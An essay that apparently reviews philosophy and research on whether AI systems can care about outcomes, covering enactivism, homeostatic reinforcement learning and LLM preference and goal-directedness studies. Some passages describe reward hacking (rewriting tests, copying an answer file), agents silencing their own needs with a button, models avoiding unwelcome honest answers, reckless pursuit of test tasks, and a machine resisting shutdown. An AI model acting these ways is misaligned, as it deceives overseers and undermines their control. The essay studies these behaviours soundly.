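A simple program with no feelings and no use for the money could do well at the gambling task. It would take ten cards from each deck, add up the results and then draw only from the two best decks. It would break even on the first 40 cards, losing $500 on the bad decks and winning $500 on the good ones. The remaining 60 cards would earn an average of $25 each, so it would finish $1,500 ahead. Real decisions are much harder because they come with no tidy record of wins and losses, and feelings may help people to make them quickly. But the task doesn't show that a decision-maker needs feelings to do well.

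In earlier work by the same group, similar patients sweated in response to wins and losses after turning over a card, but they lacked this response before choosing one. So, on Damasio's own account, the patients cared about outcomes in some ways, but their caring didn't guide them when they chose.

The laboratory agent may likewise be able to say that a mistake could close a well and still test no more carefully. The resemblance doesn't show that the causes are the same. To look for the cause, a developer could tell the agent in some trials that a mistake would be serious and in others that it would be trivial, then see whether it ran more tests in the serious cases. If it didn't, training it to check more carefully when a mistake would be more serious might fix the problem, whether or not it came to care about the well.

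## Does caring require a living body with something to lose?

The gardener loses something when a storm splits her pear tree, but it is hard to see what the laboratory agent would lose if it reported lead in the wrong vial. Enactivists, who base their account of minds on how living things keep themselves going, explain the difference by arguing that outcomes matter to a being only if it could fall apart and has to act to prevent this. A bacterium meets that condition, but most enactivists argue that no current AI system does.

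### From staying alive to having norms

The argument goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who asked in 1968 what makes an organism a single thing. A clock is a single thing because people treat it as one: we count the hands and the casing as parts of it, but not the nail it hangs from, because we want to tell the time. Jonas said that we *accord* an identity to an artefact, whereas an organism *owns* its identity. Chemical reactions inside a bacterium build its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that those reactions need, so the boundary between the bacterium and the water around it doesn't depend on anyone treating the bacterium as a single thing.

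Unlike a pebble, which remains a pebble without doing anything, a bacterium has to keep taking in food and replacing its parts to maintain this boundary, and it dies if it stops. Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

Some things are therefore good or bad for the bacterium, whatever anyone thinks of them. Sugar keeps it going and poison breaks it down. So the bacterium has norms of its own, meaning standards by which its behaviour can succeed or fail. It can fail to find sugar, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. A clock can also fail, by running slow, but that is bad only for its owner.

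Ezequiel Di Paolo added a requirement in 2005, because self-production alone distinguishes only between being alive and being dead. An organism also has to register that things are getting worse while it can still do something about it. Di Paolo and the philosopher Evan Thompson call the result *sense-making*. Sugar matters to a bacterium that can do this in a way it doesn't matter to a pebble in the same water.

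### Three conditions on agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turns this argument into a definition of agency with three conditions. The first, *individuality*, is that the system marks itself off from its surroundings, as the bacterium does. The second, *interactional asymmetry*, is that the system adjusts how it and its surroundings affect each other. For example, someone who dives off a cliff falls in almost the same way as someone who slips, but only the diver brings the fall about. The third, *normativity*, is that the system makes these adjustments according to norms that it generates itself.

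A kitten lying against its mother benefits by its own norms, but the mother does the warming, so the kitten isn't acting. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body but serves none of their norms, so it isn't an action either. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. A robot vacuum cleaner and an agent built on a language model meet them less fully.

| Condition | Bacterium | Robot vacuum cleaner | Language-model agent |
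|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Met: produces and repairs itself, including its membrane | Not met: a factory made it and people repair it | Not met: people and hardware keep it running |
| Interactional asymmetry | Met: changes how its flagella turn, and so where it swims | Largely met: steers itself around the room | Partly met: a prompt starts it, but its own plans and notes shape what it does next |
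| Normativity | Met: sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to survive | Not met: its owner wants clean floors | Not met: developers and users set its aims |

The individual in the last column is hard even to identify. It might be the trained network, the text passing through it, or the hardware, which doesn't depend on what it is processing. *Transforming Agency* (2024), which applies the three conditions to language models, compares them with the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The paper accepts that adding memory, planning and tools makes a model more of a source of its own behaviour, but holds that these additions supply neither individuality nor norms.

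*Transforming Agency* argues that norms are missing in models, citing as evidence that they don't notice their own mistakes unless someone prompts them to check. This was a fair description of early chatbots, but agents that write software now run their code, read the error messages and try again. An enactivist can reply that the standard of working code still comes from the user. That may be true, but then this argument, like Haugeland's, supports only the conceptual claim.

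Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, since other kinds of self-sustaining organisation might qualify. They also don't expect their definition to fit every legitimate use of the word. So an engineer can still call Tracker an agent, as long as she doesn't present it as a model of the kind of agency that organisms have.

Part of the definition's appeal is that it excludes thermostats, but a definition can do this without mentioning self-maintenance. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rules by which it responds to its surroundings. A thermostat fails because it always applies the same rule. Both nerve cells and computer programs could pass. Kagan and colleagues don't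 claim that passing is enough for agency, so an enactivist could accept their condition and still require self-maintenance.

### Reward as relief from a need

Some researchers have tried to build needs into machines. The usual method comes from a theory of animal behaviour in Keramati and Gutkin's *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within a range it can survive. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, reward depends on the state of the learner's own body, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the designer decides what earns a reward.

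Suppose an animal's energy level is 6 and its set point, the ideal level, is 10. Its *drive* is the distance between the two, which is 4. It eats food that adds 3, so its level rises to 9 and its drive falls to 1. The reward is the fall in drive:

reward = drive before − drive after = 4 − 1 = 3

If the animal then eats the same food again, its level overshoots to 12 and its drive rises from 1 to 2. The second helping is therefore punishing, with a reward of −1.

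Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises these rewards keeps itself as close as possible to its set point over time, provided it values sooner rewards more than later ones. Without this preference, the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an animal that went hungry for a week before returning to 10 would earn the same total of 4 as one that ate at once. If each step of delay takes 10% off a reward's value, eating at once is worth 4 and waiting two steps is worth only 3.24.

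*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews this approach and recommends it for autonomous robots. But a programmer could relabel "energy" as "tidiness" and the calculations would be the same, so the rule by itself doesn't give a machine anything to lose. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) adds a requirement of vulnerability: the worse the agent's internal state gets, the harder it must be for the agent to restore it. A starving animal, for example, may be too weak to look for food.

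### A classifier that its own mistakes can harm

In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, who helped devise the gambling task, proposed that engineers build vulnerable machines. They suggested that a machine with something like homeostasis could have something like feelings, which would help it evaluate its own behaviour and adapt when the world changed.

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested part of this idea on a small neural network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower the network's learning rate, which controls how far each example changes what it has learned, and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals, the network classified a digit and then either "ingested" it, which changed the rate, or rejected it. To decide, it simulated both options on recent images and chose the one that gave better accuracy. A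 network that misread a 3 as an 8 would wrongly predict that the digit would raise its learning rate.

The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of pairs of digits, so that pictures of zeros, for example, counted as nines. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the vulnerable one. With a swap about every 100 images, the ordinary network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the vulnerable one continued to improve.

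This probably shows only that an adjustable learning rate helps when the rules keep changing, although it looks like support for the performance claim. Man and colleagues compared their network with one whose rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted at random. They didn't compare it with a network that ran the same simulations but could change its rate at any time, without waiting for a suitable digit. The digits would pose no threat to such a network, yet it would probably do at least as well. Man and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two simple sets of images and didn't test standard methods of adjusting learning.

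### Agents that can die

More recent work uses simulated agents that can die. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) lists several examples, including a 2025 simulation in which language-model agents lose power every turn and shut down permanently at zero. Chen and Chen also built their own simulation, where each agent starts with 350 points of health that can fall but never rise. Partners ask the agent questions, some politely and some in a businesslike way, and it can answer or refuse. Either way, it can appeal for protection. If it answers, it can instead offer the answer as part of an exchange. A partner who agrees to protect the agent prevents most of the damage from that encounter.

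After 60 encounters, the agents had learned which approach worked after which kind of request. Chen and Chen then copied 400 of them and continued each life under three conditions: damage was permanent, health returned to its earlier level after every turn, or health never changed. In all three, the agents still fitted their words to their partners, and this still got them more protection. A good choice left the agent healthier on later turns only when damage was permanent, which is close to true by definition. In that condition, an agent that distinguished between partners and styles of request survived about one turn longer, out of 40, than one that treated them all alike.

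So the agents didn't need to be mortal to keep using their social skill. They acquired it while mortal, and the experiment doesn't show whether immortal agents would have acquired it too. But the agents learned mainly by keeping count of how partners had responded to each approach, and an immortal agent could do that too.

### A need that the machine can switch off

The mathematician David Spivak (2026) thinks such needs leave out the most important part of caring. In *Who cares about a computation?*, he describes caring about something as staying answerable to its actual condition, beyond any particular goal or measurement. Suppose we put a computer in charge of a patient and define success as detecting a heartbeat. The computer could succeed by playing a recording of a heartbeat while the patient dies. A nurse who cared would realise that the measurement no longer reflected the patient's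 condition and would rush to the bedside.

Spivak expects that someone will eventually build a machine that cares. He imagines an AI that looks after the servers it runs on and is bothered when they deteriorate. Repairing them would have to be the easiest way for it to stop being bothered, and he says he doesn't know how to specify this. He thinks evolution solved the problem for organisms because those that could easily silence their own warnings didn't survive. The solution is incomplete, since people sometimes drink to forget an unpaid bill.

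In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) shows that an artificial need can fail to make an agent competent if the agent has an easy way to relieve it. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a simple simulated world. They also had needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. These needs grew over time, and exploring relieved them. When Metoyer added a button that set all the needs to zero, only 2 of 80 training runs produced an agent that could do the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the button.

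The agents could have earned more reward by reaching the goal than by pressing the button. Because reward is the fall in drive, an agent can never collect more relief than the drive it starts with, which here was 0.75, and reaching the goal was worth more than that. The best plan was to press the button once or twice and then unlock the door, but the agents never learned to do it. Giving them needs to satisfy made them less competent. In one comparison, 11 of 20 runs succeeded when the agents had no needs, and 1 of 20 succeeded when they had needs and a button.

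This work used one standard learning method in very simple worlds, and a small penalty for each button press made every run succeed again. But Metoyer had to add that penalty from outside, because the agents' needs gave them no reason to prefer opening a door to pressing an equally rewarding button.

### Would a vulnerable machine care about anyone else?

A machine that wanted to survive might be less trustworthy than one that didn't, because it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Man and colleagues raise this worry and answer that machines with feelings of self-interest should also have feelings that let them understand the self-interest of others.

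Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio (2025), try to explain in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* how concern for others could grow out of self-preservation. They start with an agent that can suffer irreversible damage and therefore tries to keep its future options open. Other agents can give it more options by sharing food or information, so it benefits from keeping them healthy. An agent may also come to treat reliable partners as part of itself, much as people quickly warm to someone who moves in time with them.

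This might work between partners who need each other, but Christov-Moore and colleagues hope for robots that look after the elderly. A frail man with dementia can do little to widen a robot's options, and he isn't a reliable partner. If the robot protects others because they are useful or predictable, he is the person it has least reason to protect. No experiment has tested the proposal yet, and this would be a good case to try.

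### Is a low battery a stake?

A robot vacuum cleaner stops work and returns to its dock when its charge runs low. It seems to have a need, notice it and act on it, roughly as the bacterium does.

Enactivists can answer that a flat battery is bad for the person who wants clean floors, but not for the vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner can sit uncharged for a month and start again when someone plugs it in, whereas a bacterium that goes without food for long enough dies.

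But this answer depends on how the vacuum cleaner is built. An engineer could make a robot whose joints seized up and whose memory decayed unless it kept itself charged and oiled. If its parts actually maintained one another, enactivists who say that life isn't necessary for agency would have little reason to exclude it.

It is harder to accept that simulated agents have something to lose. When one of Chen and Chen's agents dies, a number reaches zero, but the computer is unharmed and the researchers can start again from a saved copy. Christov-Moore and colleagues observe that a simulated world usually can't alter much of the agent, including the procedure it uses to choose actions.

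### Goals that have nothing to do with survival

The need to stay alive explains why a bacterium looks for sugar, but not why anyone would want to solve a chess problem or write about Jonas. Enactivists reply that other things besides a body have to keep themselves going. *Transforming Agency* describes a person as a network of habits that support one another and fade without use. A philosopher struggling over a sentence is maintaining an identity, like the lecturer who is never finished being a teacher.

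This is a good reply, but it gives up the requirement of a living body. If habits can supply norms, someone has to explain why software couldn't have habits of the right kind. One possible explanation is that software's abilities, unlike a pianist's, don't fade with disuse. The difference is real, but engineers could remove it by making an agent's unused notes expire, and that change would be unlikely to make the agent care about chemistry.

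People also care about things that will outlast them. Suppose a woman of eighty plants an oak for her great-grandchildren, expecting to die before it is grown. If she cares about the oak, she will choose a future in which it thrives but she dies believing that it has withered over one in which it withers but she dies believing that it thrives. The enactivist can say that she plants it to maintain her identity as someone who looks after her family, but believing that the oak thrives would do more for her sense of who she is, even if the belief were false.

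Having a vulnerable body may explain how a person became able to care about anything, but it doesn't follow that everything she cares about helps sustain her. Once enactivists separate these two points, their claim is about where caring comes from, and it leaves open whether a machine could come to care in another way.

### Where the dispute turns on consciousness

A drought is bad for an oak, and the tree responds by closing the pores in its leaves, which saves water. Whether the drought *matters to* the oak is less clear, and the argument from survival to caring depends on what "matters" means.

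Saying that drought matters to an oak could mean only that the oak regulates itself to stay alive. In that sense, many things matter to many organisms, and things could matter to a self-maintaining robot even if it felt nothing. Researchers could find out whether they did by examining how the robot was built. "Matters" could also mean that the drought feels like something to the oak. In that case self-maintenance isn't enough, because few people think that trees feel thirst, and the enactivist needs a further argument that connects being alive with being conscious. Man and colleagues describe feelings as the way in which organisms *capable of mental states* experience the condition of their bodies, and don't claim that all homeostasis involves feeling.

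Enactivists disagree about whether language models make sense of anything. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, asked GPT-3 about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic. It answered that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. Like Melanie Mitchell, they attribute such answers to what people have written, and don't credit the model with understanding or feeling. Tom Froese has since taken a different view. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that language models have in practice overcome the problem of common sense, so enactivists should accept them as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological form of embodiment. Otherwise, enactivists would have to admit that a system can be this competent without making sense of anything, which would weaken their claim that human thinking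 depends on lived experience.

Spivak suggests studying how caring moves a creature to act before trying to explain consciousness as a whole. An engineer could partly study his imaginary server-keeper this way by damaging a server, blocking the easy ways of silencing the alarm, and seeing whether the AI kept coming back to the fault until it had repaired it. If it did, she would know that she could leave it in charge of the servers overnight, but she would not know whether the fault had bothered it.

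## Do current AI systems act as if outcomes matter to them?

Researchers could test for caring, in the sense of observable behavior, by damaging a server and checking whether an AI keeps returning to the fault. They have run simpler tests of this kind on language models, examining whether models rank outcomes consistently, how much of their ability they use to reach a goal, and what they will give up to get one outcome or avoid another.

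### Consistent choices

The simplest test is to offer a model two outcomes and ask which it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and because some models favour one letter, the researchers put the options in both orders. They generally asked each question ten times.

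Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea has no ranking of drinks, because her preferences form a circle. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options. Mazeika and colleagues found circles in under 1% of sets for the largest models.

They then gave each outcome a score, called its utility, which varies a little from one occasion to the next. The chance that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is

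P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If a kayak has an average utility of 2 and a horse has 1, and each varies by 0.5, the model should pick the kayak about 84% of the time. The larger the model, the better such scores predicted choices that the researchers had not used to calculate them.

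Some of the rankings were ugly. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although a model may deny such a preference if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues also reasonably conclude that GPT-4o's habit of answering "A" to some questions was its way of expressing indifference. When offered $3,000 or a car, it chose whichever was listed first. But it always took the money when the sum was $10,000, and always took the car when the sum was $1,000, in either order.

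Translating the questions, adding typing errors or rephrasing the request also changed GPT-4o's ranking little. Bigger changes in wording can have a much larger effect. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in which the individual's interests conflicted with the group's. It described the problem in two logically equivalent ways, one stressing the risk to the individual and the other stressing cooperation. The models chose the same option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% under the other. A ranking measured with one description may therefore fail to predict choices under another. This doesn't prove that the models had no preference, because people respond to wording too, and in a vote the wording may hint at what everyone else will do.

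### Choosing work and then doing it

A language model gives up nothing by preferring a kayak, and it won't receive one. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) put models in more detailed situations to get closer to real decisions. In one, the model controlled a trolley heading for five people. But Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the trolley was still imaginary. They made 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they had chosen.

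In one experiment, the models chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. Among tasks that required the same amount of text, the models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. The difference was larger in more capable models. This is odd because companies sell these models partly to do tedious work.

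In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and they strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues put the effect at −310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means the models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one without this drawback about one time in seven. This might worry a chemist who relies on a model to tell her when her favourite result is wrong.

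Having to do the work makes these choices more informative, but the work is a sacrifice only if it burdens the model, and counting the words it writes can't establish that. Wang and colleagues also relied on language models to label the questions. They couldn't trace where the preferences came from because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training. Their evidence that more capable models choose more consistently is mixed. When they left out models that strongly favoured one position on the page, the trend mostly held for questions but largely disappeared for tasks from various occupations.

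Someone may also have trained a stable preference into a model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' economic choices were broadly consistent, and then used further training to set one model's risk tolerance at chosen levels. A preference shaped this way can still be real, since parents also shape what their children want. But a laboratory that found its agent preferred accurate reports couldn't assume that the preference would survive the next update.

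### Does a preferred outcome improve the work?

A model could rank outcomes consistently without the ranking affecting anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this happens in seven models. They first worked out how each model ranked outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities from illness. On average, the rankings predicted 94% of a model's further choices.

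Next, they had the model write something for a competition: an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. A panel of three language models compared the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the contests that weren't ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no promised outcome. The models weren't already doing their best, which could otherwise have explained the lack of difference. When the prompt included a plea for effort, their entries won 76.8% of the time against entries written without it. Entries written when the prompt called the model "world-class" won 61.2% of the time against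 those written when it said "skilled".

The sponsor did affect the models' work when the promised outcome was harmful. Their entries then won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no promised outcome, even after Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen harmful causes that training had probably taught models to avoid. The causes the models themselves favoured didn't affect the work.

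*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between stated motivation and performance in a small model from Mistral. A prompt that appealed to guilt raised the model's rating of its own motivation from about 81 to 90 but did not change its performance.

Zhou and Ackerman couldn't afford to test the most advanced models, and a model may have had no reason to believe in the sponsor. Still, their results make it harder to explain a model's good work by its preferences. If a laboratory wanted its agent to test for lead more carefully, asking it to do so would apparently work better than promising it a cleaner river in return.

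### Using the whole of an ability

For a laboratory, persistence is more useful than a ranking. Success rates are a poor measure of it, because a weak model may try hard and fail while a strong one succeeds with little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what a model achieved with what it could have achieved:

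goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Picking blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model could build one of 17 cm if it used its full ability. If it builds one of 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random picking, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the model used its full ability, even if a taller tower was possible.

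In the experiment, the models could measure a simulated block as often as they liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%. Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model could measure by giving it a separate task, which was only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it measured that well every time.

In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, most did not make full use of their abilities. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of equal height, it measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It then built the towers without taking any more, and the result was poor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

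Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence more directly by making a tower of 15 blocks collapse partway through, after which the model could give up or start again. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on goal-directedness tended to rebuild more. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. But encouragement didn't bring it close to its full ability.

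This is evidence for a modest form of the performance claim. Gemini 1.5 Pro could measure well and knew that it should, and it built worse towers because it didn't keep measuring. But that kind of caring is only persistence, and a model might fail to persist for reasons other than a lack of concern. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

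The eight models are now old, and stacking blocks is a narrow test. The method also assumes that models do their best on the short measuring task. If a model holds back there too, the method underestimates its ability and overestimates its goal-directedness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may fail repeatedly because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. It therefore also examines whether the model's internal activity contains information about its surroundings and a multi-step plan.

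### Points against pain

Biologists sometimes study what animals feel by testing what the animals will give up. An animal that puts up with more cold to reach better food, but only up to a point, seems to be weighing the cold against the food. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapted this idea for nine language models.

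Keeling and colleagues had AI models choose 1, 2 or 3 to earn that many points, and told them to get as many points as possible. In one version, they added that choosing 3 would cause a moment of pain, whose strength they varied from 1 to 10 or from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In another, they added that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They ran each prompt 50 times. When the prompt didn't mention pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 every time.

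Four of the nine models made a clear trade-off in at least one version. They mostly took the points when the pain or pleasure was weak and mostly gave them up once it passed a certain strength. For GPT-4o, each extra point of pain on the numerical scale cut the odds of choosing 3 to about a fifth of what they had been. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided even the mildest pain, perhaps because Google had trained it to avoid anything harmful. Cohere's Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but took them again when the pain was "excruciating", apparently because it misinterpreted the word.

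Answering "3" causes the model no pain, and the points are worth nothing. So the experiment shows that some models can use descriptions of pain to make the kind of choice a person would make, but it doesn't show that they give anything up. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extended the game to penalties described without the words "pain" and "pleasure", such as being shut down, because a model might rely on the everyday meaning of those words or simply compare the strength of the adjectives. That is a better test of whether the trade-offs are general, but the shutdown is still only described in the prompt and never carried out.

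### Aiming at the score

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal effectively. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the task the score should measure. For example, a programming agent told to make a faulty program pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) cites research showing that systems can do well on the objective they pursue while departing from what their users intend.

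Suppose the laboratory scores its agent by comparing its answers with a file of correct ones, and the agent finds the file. It copies the answers and gets 100 vials out of 100 without testing any of them. Finding the file may have taken ingenuity and patience, but the agent's behaviour is directed at the score, since it would give the same answers if every vial held tap water.

That conclusion may be premature. Developers use rewards to change a model during training, but a model in ordinary use usually receives none, so the agent gains nothing by copying. Training may have left it with a habit of satisfying whatever checks its work. Or it may have taken literally an instruction to get a high score, in which case the laboratory is partly to blame for asking for the wrong thing. People also pursue scores at the expense of what the scores are meant to measure, as when a teacher drills a class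 on last year's exam paper.

The laboratory could find out more by testing the agent when correct answers no longer earn the highest score. It could put twenty wrong answers in the file, tell the agent that they are wrong, and leave the scoring unchanged. An agent pursuing the score would copy the errors, while one trying to identify what is in the vials would run the tests, accept a score of 80 and perhaps complain about the file. One trial would prove little, but a consistent pattern across different tasks and scoring methods would be good evidence of what the agent was pursuing.

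An agent can pursue the goal it was given with determination and still give far too little weight to everything else. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its models had pursued test tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real. More persistence would have made the problem worse, so this evidence supports the trust claim only if "caring" includes caring about other people's interests.

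### A goal, a role or a fitting reply

When a model behaves as if an outcome matters to it, there are several possible explanations. The model may really have that outcome as a goal, at least in the sense that it steers towards it in many situations. It may be playing the part of someone who has the goal, as an actor playing Macbeth appears to want the crown. Or it may aim only to produce a reply that fits.

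Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, argues that chatbots have only this last aim. He adopts Dennett's intentional stance, which doesn't set a high standard for having a mind. ChatGPT told him that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, and correctly worked out that a Balzac fan who wanted to see where the author was married should go there. Frankish says that we could have predicted such answers only by crediting ChatGPT with a belief about Balzac's wedding, and he is willing to credit it with millions more beliefs.

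But a belief alone doesn't make anyone speak. People tell each other things because they want to help, warn or impress, and Frankish can't find any need that a chatbot would satisfy by doing these things. He concludes that chatbots are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one basic desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game. In this game, the player receives text and has to produce a response that is cooperative by the standards of human conversation.

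The way developers train the models isn't enough to justify this conclusion. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) calls it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model trained to predict the next word can do nothing except predict words. The same reasoning would imply that people only ever try to leave descendants, because evolution selected them for doing so. Frankish avoids this error. He rejects the idea that chatbots only want to predict the next word, on the grounds that it would be much less useful for predicting what they write.

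Frankish's argument is weaker for agents than for chatbots. He credits people with many desires because their talk is connected with much else they do. The laboratory agent's words are also connected with its other behaviour, since it says it will test for silver and then has the robot arm add ammonia. Frankish could extend the game to include moves with a robot arm, and say that the agent tests for silver because doing so fits its instructions. This would predict its behaviour just as well, as long as the response that fits the instructions also gets the right answer.

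The preferences that Wang and colleagues found are harder for him to explain. Both versions of an alphabetising task are acceptable choices, so a desire to give fitting replies doesn't predict that a model will choose the shorter one. The model could be playing a role, since its training data includes a lot of writing by people who hate dull work. But developers train models to play helpful assistants, and a helpful assistant shouldn't mind dull work. The role would therefore have to be a more ordinary person, whom the developers didn't intend.

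Researchers can test whether a model's preference comes from a role or a goal by changing the role and keeping the outcome the same. If a model stops preferring accurate reports when a prompt casts it as a careless student, the preference came from the role. Zhou and Ackerman's results fit this explanation fairly well, because a flattering role improved the models' work but a preferred outcome did not.

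To tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal or only producing a fitting reply, researchers need a case where the exchange has already ended. Suppose a laboratory has accepted an agent's report on vial 12. A week later, while ordering reagents, the agent finds a note saying that someone had swapped the vial. Nobody has asked about vial 12, and the agent could answer the current request well without mentioning it. If the agent corrects the report anyway, and makes similar corrections in many cases unlike any in its training, the simplest explanation is that it aims to make its reports accurate.

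Looking inside the model might help even more. Mazeika and colleagues could read a model's ranking of outcomes from its internal activity, but Millière and Buckner explain that a model can contain information without using it. A stronger test is to change the model's internal state and check whether its behaviour changes. Researchers did this with a small model trained on the board game Othello. When they altered its internal record of one square, its next move changed to one that would be legal on the altered board. We would have strong evidence that a laboratory agent has a real goal if a similar change to that goal altered which reagents it chose, when it repeated a test and what it reported, regardless of the role its prompt gave it. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) has begun to trace how one model reaches its decisions in Keeling's game.

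For the laboratory, the difference between a goal and a role matters only if something could make the agent drop the part.

### Why these tests don't detect feeling

An agent could pass every one of these tests and still feel nothing when a report was wrong.

Keeling and colleagues are careful not to infer from a language model's choices that it feels pain. When a rat gives up food to avoid a shock, we think it feels pain partly because its nervous system is much like ours, so the same behaviour probably has the same cause. Language models don't have that similarity to us, and they have learned from countless descriptions of people avoiding pain, which is an obvious alternative explanation for their choices. A model could represent how strongly pain motivates people and use this to answer as a person would, without being motivated by pain itself.

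Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on words by adding a pattern associated with pain directly to a model's internal activity. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) re-examines this work. The models could press a harmful button or one that turned on a desk lamp, and they chose the harmful button more often with the pain pattern than with a similar pattern for sadness. The difference was 22 to 68 percentage points when the button harmed photographs, and 13 to 47 when it harmed the model's own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. When the other option was a switch connected to nothing, the sadness pattern led to harmful choices about as often as the pain pattern in some of the models. According to the paper's subtitle, the models did not report the pain states.

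This is better evidence than a choice between numbers in a game, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its behaviour changed too. But a state can affect a model's choices the way pain does without the model feeling pain. The missing reports don't show whether the model feels anything, since a model may fail to report a feeling it has or describe one it lacks.

Failing the tests also wouldn't show that a model feels nothing. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that if a model doesn't work better for an outcome it prefers, it may lack the feelings that accompany motivation in people. That is possible, but feelings don't always affect performance. A man with a toothache, for example, may translate a page of Chinese as well as he did the day before.

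## What does it take to pursue a scientific goal?

Identifying the ions in a vial is routine because someone has already chosen the question and the methods for answering it. Research is more open-ended. Suppose the laboratory asks its agent to find out why the wells in a valley contain lead. The agent has to decide which wells to sample, whether to suspect the pipes or an abandoned mine, and when it has enough evidence to stop. Some philosophers doubt that a system can do this as a scientist does unless the goal is its own or it is committed to getting the answer right. Others point out that somebody has to judge how bad a wrong answer would be.

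### Goals that come from other people

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepts that AI systems can be minimal agents and can set goals, but she holds that these are only sub-goals serving a larger goal that people gave them. Her example is a program that monitors its users' mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, the program overestimates the risk of self-harm and urges the user to get help. Nobody told it what to advise this particular user, but its caution makes sense only because its designers wanted people to seek help. Similarly, if the laboratory agent decides to sample the well nearest the mine, it does so to help answer the laboratory's question.

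Popa contrasts AI systems with animals, which have survival and reproduction as goals whether or not anyone is studying them. She argues that even if engineers built artificial organisms that had offspring, we would explain the offspring by the aims of the research project.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that an autonomous agent needs goals that originate in itself, a decent range of options, and the ability to revise the values by which it chooses. To illustrate a lack of options, they borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under oppression, because others imposed the systems' values on them and the systems can't question those values. The comparison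 is a good one for autonomy, but it gives no reason to expect bad research, since someone with an oppressive upbringing can be an excellent chemist.

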